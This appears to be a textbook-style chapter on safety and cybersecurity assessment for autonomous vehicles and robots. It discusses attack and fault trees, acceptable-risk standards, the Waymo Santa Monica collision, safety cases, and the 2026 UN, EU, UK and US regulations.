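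- **Mutual reinforcement:** a measure for one also helps the other. For example, a robot that checks its incoming commands for corruption may also detect some tampering.
- **Conditional dependency:** one requires the other. An emergency brake is only safe if attackers cannot replace its software.
- **Independence:** the measures do not affect each other.

Many joint methods combine fault trees with attack trees. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. In Kolb and colleagues' example of the door, something goes wrong if the lock fails to close, or if there is a fire and the door is locked. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. In a joint tree, an analyst can add the ways a person could cause a failure such as "the lock fails".

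Fault trees and attack trees combine probabilities differently. Suppose either of two independent faults, with probabilities of 1% and 2%, would disable a robot. The probability that at least one occurs is 1% + 2% − 0.02%, or 2.98%. If the 1% and 2% are instead the chances of success of two alternative attacks, an attack tree uses the larger figure, 2%, on the assumption that the attacker will choose the better route. That figure is too low if the attacker tries both, as someone with plenty of time probably would.

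*D4.3 Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022), from the European robotics research project SESAME, treats a security violation as a kind of failure. Analysts can then put an attack anywhere in a model that a failure could go, and apply the same risk estimate to both. The project tested this on a drone, in a case based on inspecting power stations and controlling pests in vineyards. The method is good for tracing an attack's consequences, but putting an attack into a fault tree does not supply a reliable probability for it, and a single risk estimate for attacks and failures can hide the lack of one.

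Companies can also choose how closely to merge safety and security work. Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach* describes a unified approach, in which the safety team extends its usual hazard analysis to cover malicious events. The alternative is to keep the analyses separate but coordinate them, as in a framework by Johnson and Kelly. Zhao, who describes the framework, says the two teams exchange information at agreed points.

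Zhao gives an example that favours keeping security and safety questions separate. A manufacturer argues that its car can handle every identified hazard, but an attacker gets around the check on software updates and changes how the car perceives objects. If reviewers call this simply a safety problem, they may ask whether the list of hazards is long enough and never ask for evidence that the update check works. Separate analyses would make reviewers more likely to ask for that evidence, provided the teams share their results.

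No method yet resolves the conflicts between safety and security. Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 modelling methods and found that none had introduced a new way to represent the interactions between the two, or a new measure of the trade-offs. *D4.3 Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* cites a comparison in which Lyu and colleagues found no algorithms for resolving such conflicts. An analyst can use these methods to discover that a safe stop makes a robotaxi easier to immobilise, but the company still has to judge how readily the car should stop.

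### UN Regulation 155

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for vehicles with electronic control units, whether or not they drive themselves. According to Automotive World, it became mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and was to cover all new vehicles in participating markets, such as the European Union and Japan, from July 2024. The United States does not take part, so American robotaxis can operate there without this approval.

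One of the two approvals a manufacturer needs is a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the company's procedures for finding and dealing with threats. The certificate lasts up to three years, but the authority can withdraw it earlier. The procedures must cover development, production and the time afterwards until no vehicle of that type remains on the road.

The other approval is for each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. The authority checks the documents and has a sample of the measures tested on a vehicle, with an emphasis on the highest risks. The regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including false satellite positions, interference with sensors, tampered updates and attackers tricking owners into loading harmful software.

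After approval, the manufacturer must keep the risk assessment current, watch for attacks on vehicles in use and correct serious weaknesses within a reasonable time. It must also report to the authority at least once a year and confirm that its protections still work. Suppliers cannot get approval themselves, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, so the manufacturer must pass security requirements on to any supplier whose parts could create a risk.

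The regulation sets no acceptable rate of successful attacks, and terms such as "proportionate" and "reasonable" leave much to the authority's judgement. To limit differences between countries, authorities must share their methods and criteria in a common database, where others can comment. The regulation also requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment, which is literally impossible because nobody can list every threat, just as nobody can list every hazardous driving scenario. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Placing a traffic cone on the bonnet does not seem to count as such a threat, so an approved car could still be easy to immobilise.

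### US rules for medical devices

In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the American law on medical devices. The section covers "cyber devices", which include devices and software that can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to cyber threats, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023). A networked surgical robot would normally qualify. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the manufacturer must show reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are "cybersecure".

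ComplianceHub's *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance* lists the manufacturer's main duties. Before sale, the manufacturer must demonstrate secure design, submit a plan for monitoring vulnerabilities once the device is in use, and provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components. These duties also apply to the 510(k) route, so a robot that reaches the market because it resembles an older one still needs its own cybersecurity documents.

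If researchers find a flaw in a common piece of software, the manufacturer can use the bill of materials to check which of its robots contain that software, without examining each product from scratch. Engineers still have to find out whether an attacker could reach the flaw and whether it would affect the movement of an arm, because the bill of materials does not include this information.

In February 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on the cybersecurity design, labelling and documents it recommends for medical devices (FDA, 2026). The guidance replaces a June 2025 version and is not binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), although the duties in section 524B are law. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), also connects these duties with the False Claims Act, which lets the government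 recover money it paid because of false claims. A manufacturer that misrepresents the security of a robot it sells to public hospitals could therefore have to repay money as well as face a delayed approval.

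## How safe is safe enough

Even if assessors knew exactly how often a machine would hurt people, they would still have to decide whether to allow it. That decision also depends on what they compare the machine with, how much further improvements would cost and who gets hurt. Regulators and engineers use several standards, and the same machine can meet one and fail another.

### Four standards of acceptable risk

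Suppose a town wants to replace its buses with driverless shuttles. The buses injure ten people a year, and the shuttles would injure eight on the same routes.

One standard, from British workplace safety law, requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must keep adding protective measures until the next one would cost grossly more than preventing the harm is worth. If extra cameras cost $50,000 a year and prevented two injuries a year, or $25,000 per injury, the operator would probably have to install them, even though the shuttles are already safer than the buses. The operator could leave out a second radar that cost $4 million a year and prevented one injury every ten years, or $40 million per injury. Regulators usually also set an upper limit on risk, since otherwise a very dangerous machine could pass just because it was expensive to improve.

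A simpler standard is that the machine must be at least as safe as what it replaces. The shuttles meet this standard, with eight injuries a year against the buses' ten. They would not meet it if the town would otherwise have bought new buses with automatic braking, which injure only six people a year.

A positive balance of risk means that the whole population suffers less harm with the machine than without it, including indirect effects. Suppose the shuttles are so cheap to run that the town doubles the service, which raises injuries from eight to 16 a year. If the new passengers would otherwise have driven cars and injured nine people, the total is 16 with the shuttles and 19 without them, so the balance is positive. If they would otherwise have taken a tram that hardly ever hurts anyone, the total is 16 with the shuttles and ten without them, so the balance is negative, even though the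 shuttles are just as safe per mile in both cases.

Finally, a regulator can require the machine to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Suppose two of the eight people injured each year are children, whom the shuttles hit while passing a parked ice-cream van at full speed. A careful driver would have slowed down, so the shuttles fail this standard. An assessor can apply the other standards using costs and yearly totals, but must examine closely how the machine drives to apply this one.

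### The argument for early release

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model covers 500 possible futures, which differ in how quickly people replace their cars, how quickly the technology improves, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures in detail.

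| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average human | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year in which the cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved in the US by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. Over the long term, early release saved at least as many lives as waiting in every future that Kalra and Groves explored. It also saved more lives over the short term in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

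The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. At release, the cars are slightly safer than the average human driver.
2. They improve faster in wide use than in small trials.
3. Deaths in the early years do not cause a backlash that stops people from adopting them.
4. The best policy is the one that leads to the fewest deaths in total.
5. Society should therefore release the cars now and not wait for much safer ones.

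The number of lives driverless cars save in a year is roughly the number of road deaths, multiplied by the cars' share of all miles driven and by how much safer they are than human drivers. With 40,000 deaths a year, cars that drive 1% of miles and are 10% safer save 40,000 × 1% × 10%, or 40 lives, while cars that drive 80% of miles and are 90% safer save 28,800. Nearly all the benefit comes decades after release, so early release helps mainly by starting the slow replacement of human drivers sooner.

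If driverless cars are safer than human drivers from the start and never get worse, each mile they take over prevents some deaths, so it is unsurprising that waiting never saved more lives in the long term. Whether this conclusion applies to real cars depends on whether they meet those two assumptions.

### Are the cars safer at release?

A regulator could not confirm a 10% improvement in the death rate before release. An 80% chance of detecting such an improvement requires about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula RAND used in its earlier study of test-driving. Waymo would need about 255 years to drive that far at 50 million miles a quarter. Detecting the same improvement in the injury rate would take only about 150 million miles, but a car that causes fewer injuries could still cause more deaths. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when cars reach a given level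 of safety.

A car that is 10% safer than the average driver may still be more dangerous than the person it replaces. If a careful driver has half the average risk, switching to a car with 0.9 times the average risk raises that person's risk by 80%. If most early buyers were this careful, early release would increase deaths until the cars were twice as safe as the average driver. If most were dangerous drivers, it would save more lives than if they were average drivers.

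### Do the cars improve through use?

RAND argues that driving software learns from experience, so it improves faster when cars cover more miles on more kinds of road. This is plausible, but developers can also learn from supervised test cars, simulators and recordings from human-driven cars. The more they learn this way, the less they need an early release to improve the software.

Experience also does not always lead to a quick fix. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the US regulator NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the new software was in every car. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no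 citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that period.

The premise matters most for a car that is slightly worse than human drivers. If such a car improved quickly only because people used it, it might cause 40 extra deaths in its first year and later prevent 28,800 a year. Someone who cares only about total deaths would have to support releasing it. Many people who accept the original argument would probably not support the release, which suggests they don't judge a policy by total deaths alone.

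### Would early deaths cause a backlash?

Kalra warned that one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could bring the industry to a halt. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and Cruise's driverless service never recovered. Kalra thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

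RAND's two futures give an idea of how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose a backlash would keep driverless cars off the roads until after 2070, so that they saved nobody, and that waiting until 2040 would remove this risk completely. If the probability of a backlash is p, early release saves (1 − p) × 1.1 million lives on average. This is less than the 580,000 saved by waiting only if p is above 47%. If the backlash only delayed the cars until 2040, early release would do about as well as waiting. The threat of a backlash therefore justifies a long delay only if the backlash is likely and would last, though it could easily justify a short delay.

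RAND cites studies showing that people have little tolerance for mistakes by machines. Regulators cannot determine from this how many times safer than human drivers driverless cars should be. The attitude may be reasonable, since a careful driver has good reason to want a car that is much safer than the average driver.

### Deaths that fall on different people

The fourth premise is that a death counts the same whoever dies. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 800,000 ride in cars and also walk, while 200,000 only walk. Everyone has the same risk of being killed while walking. Driverless cars then replace human drivers and halve the number of deaths.

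| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people in cars | 80 a year | 10 a year |
| Deaths of pedestrians | 20 a year | 40 a year |
| All deaths | 100 a year | 50 a year |
| Risk to someone who rides and walks | 120 in a million | 52.5 in a million |
| Risk to someone who only walks | 20 in a million | 40 in a million |

The change is clearly good when judged by total deaths. People who only walk still face a lower risk than people who ride. But the walkers' risk has doubled, from four deaths a year to eight, because of a technology they don't use and may not have agreed to.

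Any safer car will be in some crashes that a human driver would have avoided, so it will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. If the car lowered everyone's risk, everyone would still have had a good reason to accept it beforehand. The objection here is that people who only walk have no such reason, because anyone could predict that their risk would rise.

A rule that no group's risk may rise would protect pedestrians, but if the only alternative to driverless cars is to keep human drivers, the rule would result in 50 more deaths a year. There will often be other options. If lower speeds on residential streets brought pedestrian deaths back to 20, nobody would be worse off, and a regulator who wanted risk as low as reasonably practicable would probably insist on the lower speeds. Assessors can look for such measures only if they report the risk to each group as well as the total.

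Waymo's record shows no such shift onto pedestrians in general, since its injury crashes with pedestrians have fallen even more than its injury crashes overall. A smaller group could still be worse off without much effect on that figure. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long worked on self-driving car safety, says in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the available data suggest Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses. Waymo says they are better. Koopman does not show how he calculated his estimate, so it is better treated as a reason to collect data than as a finding.

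If a surgical robot halves complications overall but causes more of them in patients with heavy scarring, surgeons can often avoid the added risk by operating on those patients by hand, and each patient can refuse the robot. Added risk to one group is harder to avoid with autonomous weapons. An army that sends machines instead of soldiers lowers the risk to its own people but may raise it for civilians, who have no say in the decision.

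### Negligence in a single crash

Koopman also objects to relying on statistics when a machine behaves negligently in a particular case. He argues that the public will accept robotaxis only if they compare well with human drivers crash by crash. Elsewhere he concedes that judging them this way may not be best on purely utilitarian grounds, but he expects society to demand it.

A machine that saves many lives could fail a strict version of this test. Suppose driverless cars avoid 90 of every 100 crashes that human drivers would have had, but cause five new ones that any careful person would have avoided. They have 15 crashes instead of 100, but someone who looked only at the five new ones would conclude that the cars were dangerous.

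Those five crashes still matter. The law does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light after 30 years without an accident, and there is no obvious reason to excuse a company because its other cars did well. A single crash may also be stronger evidence about a fleet than about human drivers, because all the cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake. A sensible regulator could use total harm to decide whether the cars may operate, and individual crashes to decide what the company must correct. This works less well if the company cannot correct the behaviour, or if one crash is bad enough to end public support.

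### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the event from video in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 3, 2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. Police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

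Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimated from its model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. That impact would have had at least five times as much energy, because energy rises with the square of speed.

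The comparison starts when the girl comes into view, with the human driver already travelling at 17 mph. Koopman objects that a careful driver would have been going more slowly, because a child stepping out between cars is not unusual at school drop-off time. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

A small difference in approach speed would have mattered a great deal. For a car that brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. For the Waymo, that amount was at least

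17² − 6² = 253,

and the square root of 253 is 15.9. With the same distance for braking, the car could have stopped completely from just under 16 mph.

The same reasoning applies to the modelled human. If the driver takes one second to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared and slows from 17 to 14 mph before reaching the girl, she was about 8.9 metres away when the driver first saw her. That is enough distance to stop from just under 14 mph, so an attentive person who approached at 13 mph might have avoided her, despite reacting more slowly than the Waymo. These figures are rough and assume that she would have stepped out at the same distance from the car.

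William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, while many people do not. The Waymo that struck the child may well have done better than a typical driver would have, but worse than a careful one.

It is less clear whether the car had been speeding. The limit was 25 mph at the point of impact but 15 mph in a zone that ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, and the NTSB's preliminary findings do not give the car's speed inside that zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably over the limit moments before the crash. But the car may have sped up after leaving the zone, since it would need only about 4 metres to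 speed up gently from 15 to 17 mph.

In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA said it would investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day, the school and the children nearby. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and also examines how the software is meant to behave in school zones. NHTSA later asked Waymo how it identifies these zones and chooses a speed limit there, but the answers are blank in the public copy of the company's reply. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video.

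The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and when the new school-bus inquiry began in November 2026, news reports still gave no outcome for NHTSA's investigation of the collision.

### A modelled driver or a set of behaviours

Waymo compared its software with its own model of a driver who is always attentive. It introduced its methods for such comparisons in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022). In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues distinguish between staying out of a dangerous situation and responding well once in it. They used the model to test only the response, by simulating 16 situations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the crashes and the modelled driver avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the modelled driver.

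This is a demanding test of a car's reactions, but it tests caution much less. A car could pass it after driving too fast past a school, as long as it braked sooner than the modelled human would have from the same speed.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, the Reference Driver, developed with the Delft University of Technology. The modelled driver constantly updates its expectations about other road users and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo says the model can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. It could help answer Koopman's question about the approach to the school, but its answer would depend on how strongly the modelled driver expects a child to appear between stopped cars. Someone has to decide how much caution is reasonable and build that into the model. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial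 use, so outsiders can examine such choices.

International rules leave the choice of method open. The new UN regulation requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers explain how they apply this concept. They could compare the system with a reference driver, as Waymo does, or assess the system's behaviour, for example by checking that it slows down near children and leaves room for car doors to open.

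A later revision of the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the careful driver a general, technology-neutral comparator. It allows manufacturers to combine approaches and does not presume that any one is better. Manufacturers should also account for differences between countries, and select and interpret data on human drivers appropriately.

The choice between a modelled driver and a list of required behaviours can decide whether a car passes. The Waymo in Santa Monica did better than the careful human under a test that compares impact speeds from 17 mph, but failed under a rule that cars must pass a school at drop-off time slowly enough to stop for a child who steps out. A manufacturer could choose whichever approach suits its car, unless the approval authority asks for both. There are still good reasons to allow either approach, since a list of behaviours will always omit something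 and a modelled driver may lack the foresight of a real one. The guidance is a draft and could change.

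## Safety cases, certification and monitoring

Certification is the decision, based on evidence, that a company may sell or use a machine. Depending on the country, a government authority or the manufacturer has to make this decision, even when the evidence is incomplete and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The decision can be wrong, so regulators need a way to monitor how the machine behaves in use.

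### Tests with pass marks

The simplest kind of evidence is a test that the machine either passes or fails. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), contain several. In one, another road user cuts into the automated vehicle's lane. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is at least

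v/2b + 0.1 + 0.3/2 seconds.

In this formula, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, and b is the vehicle's hardest braking, normally 6 metres per second squared. The brakes start to act after 0.1 seconds. They then take 0.3 seconds to reach full force, which adds about 0.15 seconds to the limit. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. If the other road user cuts in with less time than that, the vehicle may hit them and still pass the test.

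Anyone with a test track can repeat such a test, and manufacturers know in advance what they must achieve. But a pass mark can reward the wrong behaviour. If a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist who crossed from a hidden position, the same regulation requires it to have slowed by at least 20 km/h before impact. The Waymo in Santa Monica slowed from about 27 km/h to just under 10, a reduction of roughly 18 km/h. Read literally, the rule might fail that car but pass one that approached at 50 km/h and hit the child at 30, with more than nine times the energy. The regulation also requires vehicles to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but does not specify how much they should slow down.

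Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make the law on automated vehicles more concrete. One is to use metrics and checklists, and the other is to define terms such as "safety" and "risk" precisely. With precise definitions, a manufacturer would have to explain why its vehicle meets them, and a list of passed tests would not be enough.

### Approval and self-certification

The EU and the United States differ on who checks that a vehicle meets safety requirements. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that EU authorities test and approve a type of vehicle before it can go on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The American regulator, NHTSA, can investigate afterwards and require a recall.

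With prior approval, someone other than the manufacturer looks for problems before the public is exposed to them, but the process takes time and the authority usually knows less about the software than its developers do. Self-certification is faster and leaves responsibility with the people who know the machine best, but they also have the most to gain from selling it. It works well when the requirement is clear enough for the regulator to buy a car, repeat the test and catch a false claim. American law therefore requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective.

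In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to let cars without manual controls omit the brake pedal. According to Mondaq (2026), every car would still have to stop within the distances set by the existing braking standard, but for a driverless car the measurement would start when the driving system sends the electronic command to brake. An inspector can check this exactly. But a car could pass and still decide to brake too late, as Uber's test car did in Tempe, because the test starts only after that decision.

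### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023), in a report on low-speed automated vehicles, wanted the evidence to cover safety analysis, testing and the company's safety management. The argument must explain why this evidence is complete enough to support the claim. HORIBA MIRA proposed that the manufacturer write a safety case for the vehicle and the operator write another for its deployment, since a shuttle that is safe on a quiet campus may not be safe on a busy street.

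A full safety case has many linked claims. The invented example below covers only one, about a driverless car that encounters school buses. In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, because children may be crossing.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 |
| Argument | The car recognises the bus and its signals, stops, and waits until the signals go off. If it is unsure, it asks a remote assistant |
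| Evidence | 3,000 encounters on public roads without a violation, plus track tests with a real bus |
| Attempt to defeat the claim | Low sun behind the bus may hide the flashing lights, and only 60 of the 3,000 encounters took place in such light |

By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation support the claim on average. But 60 such encounters in low sun show only that the car illegally passes fewer than one bus in 20 in those conditions. If low sun is more common on the roads where the company wants to expand, the average violation rate there could be much higher.

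The developers might run further tests to show that the cameras see the lights just as well against the sun. If the cameras do not, the developers can improve them, or narrow the claim by keeping the cars away from school routes at those hours. They cannot reasonably cite the 3,000 encounters again, because the objection is that most of those encounters were of the wrong kind.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, including driverless cars. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman led the drafting. Much of it lists topics that a safety case has to address, such as maintenance, pedestrian behaviour and the ways machine learning can go wrong. The lists are useful because people who write a safety case from scratch tend to forget the same topics.

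Under UL 4600, the developer of a driverless car chooses its own safety targets and has to justify them. The standard sets no maximum rate of harm and does not prescribe particular sensors or road tests. Someone independent of the development team must assess whether the developer's argument is complete and sound. A car can therefore conform to the standard without being safer than a human driver, if the developer chose a weak target and the assessor accepted the reasons for it.

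UL 4600 also requires developers to check the safety case against what happens on the road. They choose safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim to be false. For the invented car, one indicator is the number of school buses it passes per 1,000 encounters. If that number rises above one, the claim is wrong and the developer has to correct the car or the argument, even if no child has been hurt.

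*In-use monitoring of AVs*, from the British transport research company TRL, proposes something similar. The regulator would set minimum monitoring requirements for all vehicles, and each manufacturer would add whatever monitoring its own safety case needs.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod Review

People who set out to show that a machine is safe may notice mainly the evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, has argued that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias.

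The best-known example is the loss of a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

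An independent assessor can strengthen a safety case by looking for reasons to reject each claim, as in the example of the low sun. People often blame the failures of safety cases on the lack of such a challenge, but the Nimrod's safety case did have an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed in that role too. To be independent in practice, an assessor probably needs access to the raw data, time to run separate tests, and an income that does not depend on the manufacturer's goodwill.

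Confirmation bias can affect testing as well as safety cases, because a manufacturer that has to pass a set of tests can just as easily persuade itself that they cover everything important. A safety case at least sets out the reasoning in writing, so a critic can point to the step that fails. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", which might remind the people writing them to look for danger.

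### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle-rules forum approved two closely related texts on automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both apply from Level 3 upwards. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

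The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards, from development until the vehicles go out of use. Internal and external auditors check that it follows these procedures. The manufacturer must test in simulators, on tracks and on real roads, and its safety case must then show that no unreasonable risk remains. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a government approval authority reviews the case under Regulation 185, while under the Global Technical Regulation the reviewer depends on the country. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events. Each vehicle must also record data about its automated driving.

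Neither text contains a numerical limit on harm. Sidley, describing the draft Global Technical Regulation, quotes requirements such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but finds no objective, quantitative ones. The omission is justified because nobody could confirm a very low death rate before release. A numerical limit would therefore tempt manufacturers to produce a calculation that no authority could check.

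Two authorities may reach different decisions on the same evidence. Countries that apply Regulation 185 will recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the most lenient authority and then sell the car in stricter countries. The guidance document, due in March 2027 at the earliest, should make decisions more consistent. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

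### The legal position of the two texts

The vote in June did not bring Regulation 185 into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected wait as about a month. But under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, 2026, the regulation counts as adopted only after six months, on about January 30, 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 treaty have objected by then. If the treaty had 60 parties, for example, it would take 13 objections to stop the regulation.

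If Regulation 185 is adopted, it enters into force the same day. It will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date. On this timetable, authorities could begin approving cars about two months before the guidance is ready.

Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a separate 1998 treaty, whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It binds manufacturers only if a country puts some or all of it into national law, and countries may adopt stricter rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on July 30, 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

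### The European Union

The EU adopted its own regulation in 2022, ahead of the UN. It allows the approval of driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, as well as cars that park themselves. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a level of risk higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations.

A footnote goes further than the UN texts and suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death in 250 million miles, less than half the American rate in 2013. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to demonstrate this rate, nearly three times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify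 them.

The approval authority checks the manufacturer's argument against the requirements and uses spot checks and tests to see whether the company does what its documents describe. If the authority is satisfied, the remaining risk counts as acceptable under the regulation for the vehicle to enter service. The manufacturer, not the authority, remains responsible for safety throughout the system's lifetime, even after certification.

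Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers may also register no more than 1,500 of these vehicles of a type per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). A company would need about two years to register a fleet the size of Waymo's as a single type. If each car drove as far as a Waymo does, 1,500 of them would cover roughly 100 million miles in a year, which would mean about one death at the American death rate of 2013. The cap therefore limits the harm from a mistaken approval while still allowing enough driving to measure the injury rate.

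The same act of March 2026 prepares for lifting the cap, starting with automated valet parking. These vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in their path. The approval authority sets the pass marks for the tests. Parking is a sensible place to start because a car at walking pace can stop almost at once and an error is unlikely to kill anyone.

### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs both approval and a separate government authorisation as self-driving. To authorise it, the government must decide that it can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If the vehicle later breaks traffic law, the regulator can penalise that company and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn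 what went wrong rather than to assign blame.

Ministers have to issue a statement of safety principles, which the Act ties to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. They were still consulting on it in the summer of 2026. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, says type approval will use the new UN regulation, including its requirements for a safety case and safety management. The paper also discusses whether the principles should refer to specific behaviours. In 2025 the government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

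The two decisions could catch different problems. A vehicle might satisfy the UN regulation based on tests abroad but be untested on British roundabouts, and an authority that checks only whether the vehicle type is approved might miss this.

### The United States

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that the brakes, lights and other equipment meet the usual standards, and the states set their own rules on who may operate driverless cars. NHTSA proposed a programme called AV STEP, in which companies would have undergone independent assessment and published more data in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards. The agency withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, two days after the UN forum approved its own regulations.

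AV STEP was voluntary, and NHTSA concluded that few companies would join. Mondaq quotes an industry group that expected the reporting burden to outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be mandatory. The industry's objection illustrates the weakness of voluntary certification, since a company already allowed to operate without it has little reason to undergo an assessment.

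Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA plans to ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" driverless cars should have, and then develop tests to measure them. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. This approach suits American law better than a safety case, because NHTSA could repeat the tests itself. But, as with other pass marks, a car may do well in the listed situations and badly in similar ones.

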